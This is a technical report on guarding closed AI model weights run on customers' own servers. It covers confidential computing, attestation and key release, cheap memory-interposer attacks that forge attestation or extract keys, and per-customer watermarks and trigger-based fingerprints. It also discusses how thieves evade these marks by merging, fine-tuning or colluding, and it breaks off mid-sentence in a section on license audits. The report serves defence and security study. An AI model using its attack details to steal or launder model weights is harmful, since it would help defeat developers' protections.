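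All three attacks on disguises rely on a public model that resembles the secret one. Mistral built Miqu from Llama 2, so an attacker would have had such a model, but a model trained from scratch would have no public relative. The largest language models in the *Game of Arrows* and Collapse experiments had about 1.5 billion parameters and only sorted text into categories, an ability that is easier to restore than holding a long conversation.

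Saini, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise*, describe an attack that exploits a shortcut in how the masks are made and doesn't need a public model. When a protected area computed the effect of a fresh mask each time, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 took 187 seconds to produce its first token. Mixing every mask from ten prepared ones cut this to 3.6 seconds. But all such mixtures share a pattern that an attacker can learn from a little over ten samples and then filter out, which exposes the secret shuffling. In a simulation, the attack took about six minutes per layer, so the model's 32 layers would take a little over three hours. The rebuilt model scored exactly as well as the original on math problems and produced 240 tokens per second, compared with 18 for the protected version.

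Saini and colleagues list SLIP among the systems that use prepared masks, but they did not attack it. SLIP's proof requires a new random mask each time, so this weakness would appear only if a developer reused masks to avoid the considerable work of preparing new ones. In *SLIM*, a 2026 paper that proposes another scheme, Wang, Guan and colleagues describe the existing ones as either secure but slow or fast but insecure.

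### Preventing a copy and knowing about one

Encryption makes a successful copy less likely but no easier to detect. Suppose a developer estimates a 5% chance that someone will copy the weights at a certain site, and encryption would stop four out of five people who might try. Installing it lowers the chance to about 1%. A year without evidence of a copy leaves it at 1%, because reading the decrypted weights from memory sets off no alarm. The people who still succeed are also more skilled and less likely to give themselves away later.

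If the program has to fetch its key from a key server at every start, the developer sees a request from each installation and may notice one from an unfamiliar machine. Like phone-home code, this would catch an employee who starts the complete package at home. It would not catch an administrator who copies the contents of memory after the licensed installation has fetched its key, since the developer would see only the usual request.

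A split model can show the developer much more about how the model is used if the developer runs the trusted machine. The copy on the customer's disks can't produce proper answers alone, so a second installation in another office also has to send its work to the developer's machine. A customer could block telemetry and keep using the model, but blocking this traffic would stop the model from working. The developer can count the requests, compare them with the contract and cut off an unlicensed installation. A trusted area inside the customer's own machine offers none of this unless it also reports to the developer.

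The developer can observe a thief's use of the model only while the thief needs the missing part. Someone who rebuilds that part, or who trains an imitation on a large number of the model's answers, no longer has to contact the trusted machine. The developer might notice the burst of questions used to train the imitation, if it looks different from a busy month. After that, the developer would see at most a small drop in the customer's usage.

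## Keys released only to approved hardware

Ordinary encryption does not protect a model from a customer's administrators, because they can read the machine's memory while the model runs. Confidential computing prevents this by having the processor encrypt a protected program's main memory with a key that the operating system never receives. Recent NVIDIA GPUs can extend this protection. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), the weights then stay protected in the processor, in GPU memory and on the links between them.

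Cloud companies adopted the technology to reassure customers who didn't want to trust the companies' staff. When a closed model runs on-premises, the customer operates the machines, and the developer is the one who doesn't want to trust the operator. Before releasing the key, the developer has to verify remotely that the protection is on. It does this through attestation, in which the processor and GPU supply signed evidence of their state and of the software they have loaded.

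Some developers already protect on-premises models this way. NVIDIA's examples are SpaceXAI, which works with Dell, and the speech AI company Deepgram, which works with the security firm Fortanix. NVIDIA says protected systems run at up to 98% of the speed of unprotected ones, so performance is no longer much of an objection.

### One launch under NVIDIA's design

NVIDIA offers a reference design for closed models on customers' own servers, which it last updated in June 2026. In NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow*, a launch goes roughly like this:

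1. The developer encrypts the weights and builds an image, a complete virtual machine containing the serving software. It records the image's measurement, a hash that changes if anyone alters the software.
2. The developer uploads the decryption key to a key service, along with a policy that lists the measurements, firmware and hardware states it accepts.
3. Whoever operates the servers starts the image as a confidential virtual machine, whose memory the host computer can't read.
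4. A checking program, the verifier, sends the virtual machine a random number that it uses only once.
5. The virtual machine collects signed evidence from the processor and the GPU. The evidence includes the random number, so nobody can replay an answer recorded on an earlier day.
6. The verifier compares the evidence with the policy. It rejects an altered image, unexpected firmware or a GPU with its protection turned off.
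7. If everything matches, the key service sends the key through an encrypted channel into the virtual machine.
8. The virtual machine decrypts the weights inside protected memory and begins to answer requests.

Editing the program defeats an ordinary license check but not this one, because hardware that passes this check receives a key that editing can't produce.

The signature on the evidence works on the same principle as the signature on a license file, but the signing key is inside the customer's processor instead of at the software vendor's offices. The processor's manufacturer vouches for the key with a certificate. Anyone who extracts the key can sign false evidence.

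### Risks outside the design

NVIDIA is candid about the limits. In NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model*, the company says the design stops an administrator from reading the virtual machine's memory, taking unencrypted weights from a disk, finding the key where virtual machines usually store secrets, or attaching debugging tools. It does not protect against:

- a malicious image from the model's developer;
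- vulnerable serving software inside the virtual machine;
- an application that logs prompts and answers;
- a compromised administrator of the attestation or key-release service;
- side channels, meaning indirect clues such as timing or patterns of memory access;
- physical attack.

The malicious image and the logging threaten the customer's data, and the other four can expose the weights.

*AMD SEV-SNP* (2026) notes that attestation proves what code a machine loaded, not that the code is correct. If a bug in the serving software lets a user take control of the virtual machine, the user can access the decrypted weights while the measurement still matches. After fixing the bug and approving a new image, the developer also has to remove the old image's measurement from the policy. Otherwise the customer can start the old image from a backup, receive the key and exploit the known bug.

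Some attacks on the protected memory itself need only software. *Mior* (2026) describes one on SEV-SNP, AMD's protection for virtual machines, in which whoever controls the host can read protected memory or forge valid evidence. *SKYFALL* describes another that leaks data from such virtual machines. Both attacks require control of the host, which a customer's administrators have. When a manufacturer fixes such a flaw in firmware, the developer can refuse to release keys to machines with the old version, since the evidence includes the version number. This limits the damage only after someone has published the flaw.

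ANSSI, France's cybersecurity agency, concludes in its *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) that confidential computing makes attacks harder but is not secure enough against a hostile administrator who carries out targeted, active attacks. It advises anyone worried about such attacks to choose a trusted provider or use their own hardware in a controlled location. A developer whose model has to run on a customer's hardware can follow this advice only if it trusts the customer.

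### A key service in the customer's building

NVIDIA's launch sequence places the key service on the customer's premises. This suits an air-gapped site, where the virtual machine has to get its key without an outside connection, but it also puts the key and the encrypted weights in the same building. NVIDIA assigns the service to a separate key-release authority, which by default has no administrative rights over the servers. If that authority is another department of the same customer, a cheating customer controls both the key service and the servers.

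*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs, treats it as a serious flaw if anyone other than the model's owner controls the key service and only software rules protect it. The owner can then no longer be sure the weights are safe, because whoever hosts the service is technically able to decrypt them. Without breaking any encryption, someone with permission to edit the key-release policy could add a rule that admits their own machine.

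The developer could run the key service itself, which would fit ANSSI's recommendation that the key provider be separate from whoever operates the host. ANSSI warns, however, that the whole system stops if the key provider, the host or the link between them fails. An air-gapped customer couldn't use such a service.

The key service can also run on site inside protected hardware, so that its operator can't read the keys. Pattern Labs and Anthropic consider this option, which removes the outside connection but is difficult to build. The key service then depends on the same kind of hardware as the model, so one successful attack on that hardware might expose both.

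NVIDIA's design allows for storing keys in a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that would be harder to open than an ordinary server. But in October 2025 ANSSI knew of no such module that could check a virtual machine's evidence itself. Other software would have to check the evidence and tell the module to release the key, and whoever controlled that software could tell the module to release the key without checking.

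### OPAQUE's Weight Custody Manifest

A developer that suspects a customer can disable the model's key. NVIDIA's *Appendix E. Failure Modes and Acceptance Tests* includes a test for this, which passes if decryption fails when the virtual machine starts. A machine that already has the key could presumably keep running until someone restarts it.

OPAQUE, a confidential computing company, addresses this problem with its Weight Custody Manifest (WCM), an open standard released in September 2026. "WCM protects the model from the customer," its chief platform officer, Imran Siddique, told Pogorelec (2026), in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*. The manifest identifies the weights and carries a signed policy for releasing the key. The model launches much as it does with NVIDIA's system, but the permission expires. In the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on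 Customer Infrastructure*, Siddique explains that the serving software must renew its permission at set intervals or stop answering and wipe the key.

The length of the interval involves a compromise. Suppose each permission lasts $T$ hours and the software tries to renew it when half the time is left. A customer whose permission the developer revokes can then keep running for up to $T$ hours, while an honest customer can lose its connection for up to $T/2$ hours without an interruption:

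| Permission lasts | Longest use after revocation | Connection failure that is always safe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 hour | 1 hour | 30 minutes |
| 1 day | 1 day | 12 hours |
| 1 week | 1 week | 3.5 days |

These limits hold only if the customer can't slow down or turn back the clock that the software uses, so Siddique tells deployment teams to connect the software to a suitable time source. Revocation also works only on software that enforces it, so it has no effect on weights that someone has already extracted.

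The public evidence for the standard is thin so far. OPAQUE reports that it ran the key exchange on an NVIDIA H100 GPU and on separate AMD and Intel servers in Microsoft's and Google's clouds. Those runs suggest the protocol works with real chips, but they took place in guarded cloud data centers, not on the premises of a customer with a reason to cheat. OPAQUE also says two independent builds of its software matched across 5,948 files. The match helps others confirm that they have the same software, but it doesn't show that the software is secure.

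The reference software passes all 91 public tests, which anyone can run. But the tests use synthetic evidence instead of reports from real processors, and they skip the cryptographic check of the GPU. In a related demonstration, Siddique gave the software an approved measurement and then an altered one. It released a placeholder key for the approved measurement and refused the other. This is a fair test of the rules in the code, and Siddique describes the test suite as a self-test, not an independent certification.

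No model developer appears to have publicly adopted the standard. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* lists OPAQUE as a partner for confidential computing in general, but this doesn't commit NVIDIA or any model developer to the manifest.

### Attacks with a small circuit board

Since 2025, several research teams have shown that someone with physical access to a server can cheaply defeat its memory protection. Each team used an interposer, a small circuit board that fits between the processor and a memory module.

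One of these attacks, Battering RAM, works on Intel and AMD servers with DDR4, an older generation of memory. KU Leuven, the Belgian university where much of the work took place, said the board costs under 50 euros and warned that an attacker could use it without leaving a trace.

The TEE.fail attack followed in October 2025. According to Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025), it extended Wiretap, an earlier interposer attack on DDR4 servers, to DDR5, the current generation. Earlier work had put the cost of such a setup at around $170,000, but Chuang, Seto and colleagues built theirs for under $1,000 with second-hand equipment (*TEE.fail*, 2026). They extracted the secret key that underpins attestation evidence from a fully updated Intel machine. They could then forge evidence, and they passed NVIDIA's attestation while running AI software with no protection.

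The DDRop attack, which became public in September 2026, is cheaper and harder to notice. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) lists $159 in parts, not counting research and assembly. An attacker has to control the server's software and visit the machine once to install the board, which takes minutes, and can do the rest through software. On Intel's TDX, a protection for virtual machines, the researchers made a rogue virtual machine pass attestation as a trusted one. They also copied a protected machine's memory and then restored its original state, leaving no sign of tampering. As The Hacker News notes, the memory copying works only in TDX's default mode, but the forged attestation also works in its stricter mode.

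| Attack | Protections affected | Memory | Reported cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Battering RAM | Intel SGX, AMD SEV | DDR4 | Under €50 |
| TEE.fail | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | DDR5 | Under $1,000 |
| DDRop | Intel Scalable SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | DDR5 | $159 in parts |

None of these teams seems to have taken a closed model's weights this way. They attacked the server's main memory, not the GPU's. But in NVIDIA's design, the decryption key passes through the protected virtual machine, which uses main memory. A customer who extracted the key could open the encrypted files, which they already have.

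The manufacturers don't dispute that the attacks work. Intel repeats in its announcement that its protection isn't meant to stop physical attacks of this kind. AMD takes the same position, and SC Media reports that neither company plans to issue mitigations for TEE.fail. An update couldn't repair Intel's current processors anyway. Chuang and colleagues say Intel told them that it can't change the memory encryption with an update. *TEE Anchor* (2026) argues that waiting for a robust hardware fix is not realistic as of 2026.

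### When the customer owns the building

The manufacturers' position makes sense in a cloud data center, where locked rooms and guards keep strangers away from the servers. *AMD SEV-SNP* states that the design assumes whoever physically hosts the machine will not attack it. On-premises, the customer hosts the machine and controls physical access to it.

A cheating customer has everything DDRop requires. It controls the server's software and can open the case without explanation or interruption. An AWS AI Factory is an exception, because the servers are in the customer's building but the customer doesn't control their software. An intruder on the network would need help from someone inside. A state could recruit a technician or tamper with a server before delivery.

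Chuang and colleagues suggest two remedies. Software could check that a server is in a secure cloud facility, but this doesn't help when the model has to run on the customer's site. The developer could instead keep a list of known processors and release keys only to those. This would stop a customer from getting a key for a machine it had bought and altered elsewhere, but not from opening a server whose processor is on the list.

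RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), which Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite, requires protection against physical attack for models at its two highest security levels. Server processors don't provide that protection, so a developer that wanted to reach those levels at a customer's site would have to supply its own locks, seals, cameras or guards, and the customer would have to accept them.

Still, confidential computing makes a large practical difference. If the model is stored in plain files, one employee can copy it in minutes. With confidential computing, someone has to plan a theft, get a specialized device, install it in an expensive server and understand how to use it. Most banks and hospitals would not do this to avoid buying another license. A state that wanted a leading model probably would, and the parts for the device cost only $159.

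### What the release log records

Under NVIDIA's *Operations and Failure Handling*, the log of key releases contains the virtual machine's identity, the version and measurement of its image, the policy version, the decision, the time, and the reason for any refusal. The log leaves out prompts, answers and keys.

Like any key server's records, this log can reveal a second installation on an unfamiliar machine, unless the customer has already broken the protection. A refusal can also be a sign that someone altered the image to get at the weights, but it may be innocent. A firmware update changes the evidence and causes refusals until the developer approves the new version.

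The developer can read the key service's log only if it receives a copy. When the service runs on the customer's premises, the customer may also control the log. The developer could require the service to send out each entry as it is recorded or, at an air-gapped site, have someone regularly deliver signed copies.

The log is also better evidence of when a key was released than of where it went. It identifies a machine, but the developer has to find out separately which building that machine is in. Research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden found a related problem in attested connections, which check a server's software but not its location. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that the team tested seven ways of tying the evidence to a connection, and none stopped an attacker from diverting the connection to another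 machine. Siddique says that the Weight Custody Manifest prevents a similar diversion of model keys by encrypting each key so that only the machine that supplied the evidence can decrypt it. An independent test of that claim would be valuable.

Forged evidence can make the log wrong about the machine. A customer with an extracted signing key could make an unprotected computer look like an approved one, and the log entry would show the right image, current firmware and a successful check. Pogorelec points out that a verifier can't tell from a valid signature whether the key was authorized or extracted from the hardware by an attacker.

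Even a completely accurate log of key releases does not record what happens to the weights afterwards. Suppose a customer has eight servers and restarts each of them once a month, which produces 96 releases a year. If someone copies the decrypted weights from one server in March, they can store the copy, run it privately or publish it without another key, and the log for the year will still show 96 releases to eight approved machines.

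## Marks that show whose copy leaked

To help trace a leak, a developer can change the weights slightly for each customer and record who got which version. If a copy turns up on Hugging Face, or another model looks suspect, the developer can check it for those changes. Mistral, which had watermarked the leaked Miqu files, may have used this method. A key-release log doesn't show which customer a leaked copy came from, and neither does the file if every customer received the same one.

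The mark has to be in the weights. Liu, Shin and Wang (2026), in *Plug-and-Play Multi-Licensee Robust Watermarking for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs*, point out that a licensee who holds the weights doesn't have to run the developer's serving software. If that software added the mark to the model's answers, the mark would disappear when someone loaded the weights into another program.

### Reading the weights or the answers

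To read a weight watermark, the developer has to examine the weights in the suspect file. If someone has posted the model publicly, the developer can download that file. If a thief keeps the weights and sells access to the model, the developer can only ask the model questions and look for a fingerprint in the answers. Researchers use these terms loosely. For example, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025) call both approaches model fingerprinting in *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models*.

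Some fingerprints occur naturally, so a developer can look for them after a leak even if it never marked the model. *ProFLingo* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) searches for strings of word fragments that make a particular model answer an easy question wrongly, for example by claiming that the sun rises in the north. Models trained further from the original are much more likely to repeat the mistake than unrelated models. The test can show which model leaked but not whose copy it was, because all customers' copies come from the same original and make the same mistakes.

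Natural traits inside the model also can't show which customer leaked it, though some are very durable. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) describes a method whose similarity score stayed close to 1 for every fine-tuned model in the test. An older measure based on the parameters showed almost no similarity after pruning, which removes parts of a model to make it smaller. A developer could use a natural trait to recognize its model and a planted mark to identify the customer.

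### A mark hidden in the weights

*Invariant-Based Robust Weights Watermark for Large Language Models* (Guo, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes how to add a watermark to a model's embedding table without retraining. The table has a row of $d$ numbers for each token in the vocabulary.

The developer first computes a small matrix $A$ with $t$ rows and $d$ columns from the embeddings of a few tokens and the weights of the model's first attention layer. Someone can reorder or rescale a model's weights so that the changes cancel out, which leaves the answers the same but alters most of the numbers. Guo and colleagues built $A$ from a product that survives such changes. The developer then marks a customer's copy as follows:

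1. It picks 50 other rows of the table at random and a secret shuffle $\pi_i$ for each row $w_i$. The rows and shuffles are that customer's key.
2. It shuffles each row and replaces the last $t$ numbers with values that satisfy $t$ equations, written together as
$$A\,(w_i \pi_i)^{\top} = 0$$
3. It divides the new values by a large factor, such as 1,000, so that they don't stand out, then undoes the shuffle and puts the row back.

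To check a suspect file, the developer recomputes $A$, shuffles the marked rows with a customer's key, multiplies the last $t$ numbers by the factor again and calculates the product. With the right key, the product should be close to zero. To decide what counts as close, the developer repeats the calculation with many random shuffles and ranks the results. A row counts as a hit if the customer's key gives a result among, say, the smallest 20%.

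A wrong key should therefore hit about 20% of the rows by luck. If the developer requires at least $\rho$ hits among $l$ rows, and each row hits by luck with probability $\beta$, the chance of a false match with one customer's key is

$$P = \sum_{k=\rho}^{l} \binom{l}{k}\beta^{k}(1-\beta)^{l-k}$$

The chance of wrongly matching a given customer is about $7 \times 10^{-10}$ for 30 hits among 50 rows with $\beta = 0.2$. With 100,000 customers, Guo and colleagues put the chance of naming a wrong one at 0.007%. The mark changed Llama3-8B's average score on ten benchmarks by at most half a point.

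### A mark hidden in the answers

Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, plant fingerprints that the developer can read by prompting the model. Each fingerprint pairs a key, the start of an ordinary English sentence, with an unusual but sensible continuation. One key is "Proteins are the building blocks of life, and they play a vital role". Most models would presumably continue with "in", but the marked model continues with "as enzymes in the body".

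To choose the response, the developer ranks all possible next tokens by the probability the unmarked model gives them. The developer skips the top tokens that together account for 80% of the probability, then picks one of the next $k = 3$ at random. A completely random response would be easier to tell apart from other models' answers, but training the model to give it would damage the model more.

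The developer then trains the model on $M$ such pairs $(x_i, y_i)$ to minimize

$$-\sum_{i=1}^{M} \log p_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)$$

where $p_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)$ is the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives response $y_i$ to key $x_i$. After every training step, the developer averages the new weights with the original ones, which limits side effects. It also mixes in text that the original model wrote. With these precautions, Nasery and colleagues planted 24,576 fingerprints in Llama-3.1-8B without a significant drop in performance.

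To test a suspect service, the developer sends it the keys and counts the matching responses. Each response was a random choice among three tokens, so a model without the mark can expect to match at most a third of them. If the developer asks $M$ keys and gets $m$ matches, with $m$ greater than $M/k$, the probability of a false match is at most

$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{2}{M}\left(m-\frac{M}{k}\right)^{2}\right)$$

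This comes to about 7 in 10 million for 60 matches out of 100, and about $4 \times 10^{-13}$ for 120 out of 200.

The large supply of fingerprints also lets the developer test more than once. Whoever runs the suspect service can see the developer's questions and block them, and once the developer reveals a key to prove its case, others can block it too. Nasery and colleagues therefore advise developers to assume that each key works only once.

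### A separate copy for every customer

Until recently, many schemes needed a separate training run for each new mark. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt2Fingerprint*, note that a developer with many licensees might need hundreds or thousands of runs for a single model. They instead train a generator once. Given a written description of a trigger and a reply, such as a customer's ID, the generator produces the small weight changes that make the model give that reply to the trigger.

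Liu and colleagues build each customer's mark from parts trained in advance. Their scheme is for mixture-of-experts models, in which a router sends each token to a few of many specialized sections, called experts. A customer's code has 16 positions, each with one of four symbols. The developer trains 64 small sets of weight changes, one for each symbol in each position, and adds the 16 that spell the customer's code to that customer's copy. When a prompt contains a secret trigger, the router picks an expert it would otherwise rarely choose, and that expert reveals one symbol of the code. The 64 sets can spell $4^{16}$, or about 4.3 billion, codes.

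For two of the models in the study, training all the parts took 1.3 and 2.1 hours on one GPU, and making each new customer's copy then took 0.6 and 3.2 seconds. The developer can read a copy's code from its weights or its answers. Using text answers alone, the developer needed 128 questions per copy and recovered 234 of 240 codes completely.

The marked models kept 96.9% of their accuracy on average, but the loss was uneven. Moonlight, a 16-billion-parameter model, fell from 67.4% to 62.7% on a set of math problems. A developer that competes on benchmark scores might not accept a drop that large.

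### How often a match happens by chance

A mark can also be a plain string of bits. Suppose each customer's copy contains a different random 64-bit mark, and the developer declares a match if at least 60 bits agree, to allow for some damage. If an unmarked model's bits behave like independent coin tosses, the chance that it matches a given customer's mark is

$$\sum_{k=60}^{64}\binom{64}{k}\frac{1}{2^{64}} = \frac{679{,}121}{2^{64}} \approx 3.7\times10^{-14}$$

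A developer with 200 customers compares the model with 200 marks, which raises the chance of a false match to about $7 \times 10^{-12}$. If it checked a million models this way, the chance of falsely accusing anyone would still be below 1 in 100,000.

The chance of a false match depends heavily on how much damage the developer tolerates. If the developer accepted 48 matching bits instead of 60, that chance would rise to about 0.8% for one model and 200 customers.

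The chance of a false match depends even more on the bits being independent. They might instead come in 16 groups of four that are always right or wrong together, perhaps because the same part of the model determines each group. At least 60 bits would then match whenever at least 15 groups did, which has a probability of $17/2^{16}$, or about 0.026%. Across 200 customers, the chance of a false match would be 5%, roughly seven billion times the original figure.

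A developer can look for such problems by running the test on unmarked models, but this can't confirm a probability as small as $10^{-14}$. A thousand unmarked models without a match would show only that false matches probably happen less than 0.3% of the time. A developer that quotes an extremely small probability has therefore calculated it mostly from assumptions.

The developer also has to commit to the marks in advance. Hong, Peng and colleagues (2026) warn in *From Bits to Beliefs* that someone who could choose how to interpret a model's answers after seeing them could find any identity they liked. They propose that the developer register a hash of the identity and the secret key with a timestamping service before releasing the model.

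### Quantized, retrained and merged copies

A leaked model rarely stays exactly as the developer shipped it, as the hobbyists' versions of Miqu showed.

Quantization does little harm to most of these marks. When Guo and colleagues quantized their three test models to 4 bits, they detected every mark meant for multiple customers in Llama3-8B and Phi3-4B, and 84% in the smaller Gemma-2B. Liu and colleagues could read at least 84% of the code's symbols from the models' answers after quantizing the attention weights to 4 bits. With access to the weights, they recovered complete codes even at 3 bits, when some of the models were practically useless.

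Fine-tuning is a harder test. Guo and colleagues trained marked models for five rounds on up to 100,000 examples. A customer-specific mark needed hits on 60% of its rows, or 30 of 50. At least 82% still counted as hits in Llama3-8B, and the worst result was 64%, or 32 rows, in Gemma-2B. Liu and colleagues report that at least 98% of symbols survived ordinary fine-tuning, but they trained for only 300 steps with two examples each. Someone adapting a stolen model for a real product would probably train for longer.

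The fingerprints of Nasery and colleagues fade gradually. Of 8,192 planted in Llama-3.1-8B, more than 60% remained after fine-tuning on a standard set of instructions. That is enough, since 60 matches in 100 already make a false match very unlikely. They also merged a marked model with Meta's own chat version by averaging the weights:

| Share of the marked model in the merged one | Fingerprints that survived |
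| --- | --- |
| 90% | 95.1% |
| 70% | 86.2% |
| 50% | 61.1% |
| 20% | 10.6% |

At a 20% share, the matches fall below the one-third that the formula allows for chance, so the developer can no longer use it to claim the model.

Hong and colleagues got much worse results for what appears to be the same method, with at most about 4% of fingerprints surviving merging. The two groups merged models differently. Nasery and colleagues left out techniques that need the unmarked original, which someone who stole a closed model normally wouldn't have. Merging also works best between closely related models, and a model that a developer trained from scratch may have no close relatives that are public.

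Pruning affects some ways of reading a mark more than others. After Liu and colleagues removed the least-used quarter of the experts from the marked layers, they could read only 69% to 77% of the symbols from the router's choices. They still recovered every code by directly reading the weight changes behind those choices, which remained in the file.

Hong and colleagues designed their fingerprint to tolerate damage. They spread a 64-bit identity over 192 ordinary questions with two reasonable answers each. The questions represent 24 bytes, only eight of which would be needed to store the identity, and the rest is redundancy. With $e$ wrong bytes and $r$ unreadable ones, the developer can recover the identity as long as

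$$2e + r \le 16$$

so it can cope with eight wrong bytes or 16 missing ones. On three models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, the identity survived every fine-tuning, merging, pruning and quantization test. Hong and colleagues used it to identify a model's owner, but a developer could presumably give each customer a different identity.

### Customers who compare copies

Individual marks have a weakness that a shared mark doesn't. If two customers compare their copies, the places where the weights differ reveal something about both marks. The customers can also average their copies to blur the marks. *Efficient, Robust, and Anti-Collusion Fingerprinting of Image Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that people who combine marked image generators can easily produce one whose fingerprint doesn't reliably match any of theirs. Its defense is to make the combined model work badly. *BlackCATT* (2026) studied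 models that several parties train together and likewise found that simple individual marks don't reliably identify people who pool their copies. Simulating such groups while training the marks made the marks harder to defeat.

For language models, Nasery and colleagues deliberately give customers overlapping sets of fingerprints. The developer assigns each fingerprint to each customer at random with probability $p$. To trace a suspect model, the developer counts how many of each customer's fingerprints appear in it. The customer with the highest count is the likely source.

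If each of 2,048 fingerprints is included in a copy with probability $p = 0.243$, values from the experiments, each copy contains about 498 fingerprints. If one customer leaks a copy, that customer scores about 498 and an innocent one about $2{,}048 \times p^2 = 121$. If three customers pool their copies, about $2{,}048 \times p^3 = 29$ fingerprints are in all three. Comparing the copies can't reveal these, because all three give the same response. An innocent customer would have about seven of the 29. In tests with 2,048 customers and groups of three, the method identified a member of the group almost every time once there were more than 2,048 fingerprints.

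Larger groups require many more fingerprints. To catch at least one member of a group of up to $K$ among $N$ customers, with a chance of failure of at most $\delta$, the number needed grows no faster than

$$2^{K} K^{K+1} \log(N/\delta)$$

Going from three colluders to four multiplies this by about 25. Nasery and colleagues doubt that large groups will form, because having to run all the copies for every question multiplies a group's computing costs.

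Tardos codes, a standard tool for tracing pirated copies, lengthen more slowly as the number of colluders rises. The developer draws a different set of odds for each position in the code and uses those odds to pick each customer's symbol. According to *ZK-Trace* (2026), the length needed grows with the square of the number of colluders, so the code for four colluders is about 1.8 times as long as the code for three. The two formulas rest on different assumptions, so the comparison is rough.

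Liu and colleagues use a code of this type. They averaged the weights of groups of copies and tried to trace the result. These are the largest groups in which they identified at least one member in every trial:

| Code | 100 customers | 1,000 customers | 10,000 customers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 16 positions, 4 symbols | 30 | 8 | 5 |
| 12 positions, 16 symbols | 100 | 64 | 20 |

The scheme does not identify anyone when the evidence is ambiguous. The test required access to the weights and covered only simple averaging, so a more careful group of colluding customers might be harder to identify.

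Few banks or hospitals would conspire with another customer to steal a model, but one person may be able to get several copies alone. An intruder could break into two customers' networks, or a dishonest buyer could license the model under two company names.

### Deliberate evasion

Most survival tests involve changes that someone might make for ordinary reasons. In *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025) instead tested schemes against an opponent who wants to avoid recognition. This opponent has the weights, runs the model as a service and knows how the scheme works, but doesn't know the secret keys. The researchers' attacks defeated eight of ten answer-based schemes completely, and the other two on 94% and 65% of the fingerprints, while the model stayed useful to ordinary customers. The eight included ProFLingo and the scheme with 24,576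 fingerprints, which some of the same researchers had invented.

Given these results, answer-based marks are weakest when a thief sells access to the model, which is also when the developer needs them most. The developer then has only the model's answers to examine, and the thief controls all of them. If someone posts the weights instead, the developer can download them and read a weight watermark, and the person who posted them no longer controls how the model answers.

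The study did not cover weight watermarks. Guo and colleagues tested their watermark against several removal attacks, and Liu and colleagues tried to remove theirs by fine-tuning against it without using its triggers. The marks survived, but each team chose the attacks on its own scheme. ArrowCloak, the weight disguise from 2025, also passed its designers' tests but held up for only about a year. Hong and colleagues' newer fingerprint uses ordinary questions and doesn't depend on any single reply, which should make it harder to evade, but hostile outsiders still need to test it.

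None of these marks would reliably survive if a thief used the stolen model's answers to train a new one. Liu and colleagues assume that the thief can't afford to do this on a large scale, which is reasonable for a small reseller but not for a state laboratory.

### From a match to a culprit

A mark doesn't alert the developer when someone copies the weights or runs the copy in private, so the developer first has to find a suspect model. Checking it is then quick. Liu and colleagues read the mark from a 7-billion-parameter model in 2.9 seconds, so a developer could check 10,000 uploads of that size in about eight hours of GPU time, plus download time. That makes routine searches of Hugging Face practical, including for renamed copies. Checking a service that sells access takes more work, because someone has to suspect it, open an account and ask a hundred or more questions.

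A match links the leaked copy to a customer's account, but it doesn't identify the person who leaked it. The customer may be the victim of a theft. If an intruder steals a bank's copy, for example, that copy carries the bank's mark. The leak could also come from the developer's own staff, who had the marked copy before delivery. Anyone with the prepared parts and the list of codes can also rebuild it. A developer should rule out a leak on its own side before it accuses a customer or uses the match in court.

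A copy takes seconds to make, so the developer could narrow the search for a leak by marking each of a customer's sites or servers separately. If it also changed the mark with every update, a leaked copy would show the earliest date someone could have taken it. But a single customer would then have several differently marked copies to compare, so the developer would need a code that resists comparison even if no two customers ever cooperate.

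Whether a mark deters a leak depends on who might take the files. An employee who knows that the files can be traced to a small team has a good reason not to post them. A cheating customer who plans to use an extra copy in-house has little to fear, since the developer will probably never get to examine it. A criminal who has broken into a customer's network may not care that the mark identifies the victim, and a state intruder doesn't intend to publish the files.

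A well-known mark might therefore deter people from publishing the weights more than from copying them. The developer would then see fewer leaks, but the absence of a leak would be weaker evidence that nobody had copied the weights. Suppose there is a 5% chance that someone has copied them, and that half of all copies would normally become public. If no copy appears for a long time, that chance falls to 2.6%. If fear of the mark cuts the share that becomes public from half to a tenth but stops nobody from copying, the chance falls only to 4.5%.

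## License audits and their record

A mark in the weights helps only after the developer has found a suspect copy, and a license audit lets the developer look for one on the customer's machines. Software vendors have used audits for decades, mostly to find customers who use more than they pay for. The resulting disputes show roughly what an audit can find.

### From clause to settlement

A vendor has no general right to inspect a customer's computers, so the contract has to grant one. Cadence's license agreement, which the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California quoted in the Yunjing order, is one example. Users must take reasonable steps to protect the software from unauthorized copying, have a mechanism to keep unlicensed people from using or copying it, and keep "full and accurate records" of their authorized use. Cadence can audit those records, make the user correct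 them, and collect any shortfall in fees.

These audit terms work well with a customer that has lost track of its licenses, but less well against one that hides a copy, because the customer keeps the records that Cadence audits.

To start an audit, the vendor sends a letter that cites the audit clause and lists the products it wants to check. The customer usually gets a few weeks to prepare. In some audits the vendor, or an accounting firm it hires, runs scripts that list the programs and users on the customer's network. In others the customer does the counting, as in cases brought by the Business Software Alliance (BSA), a trade group that pursues piracy for its members. According to Redmond Channel Partner's *How the BSA Nets Piracy Suspects* (2007), the BSA's lawyers write to a suspected company, point out that penalties can reach $150,000 per work, and usually get the company to produce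 the evidence itself in a "self audit".

The two sides then compare installations with entitlements, meaning the licenses the customer has bought. If the audit finds $I_j$ installations of product $j$, the customer owns $E_j$ licenses for it, and each license costs $p_j$, the bill is

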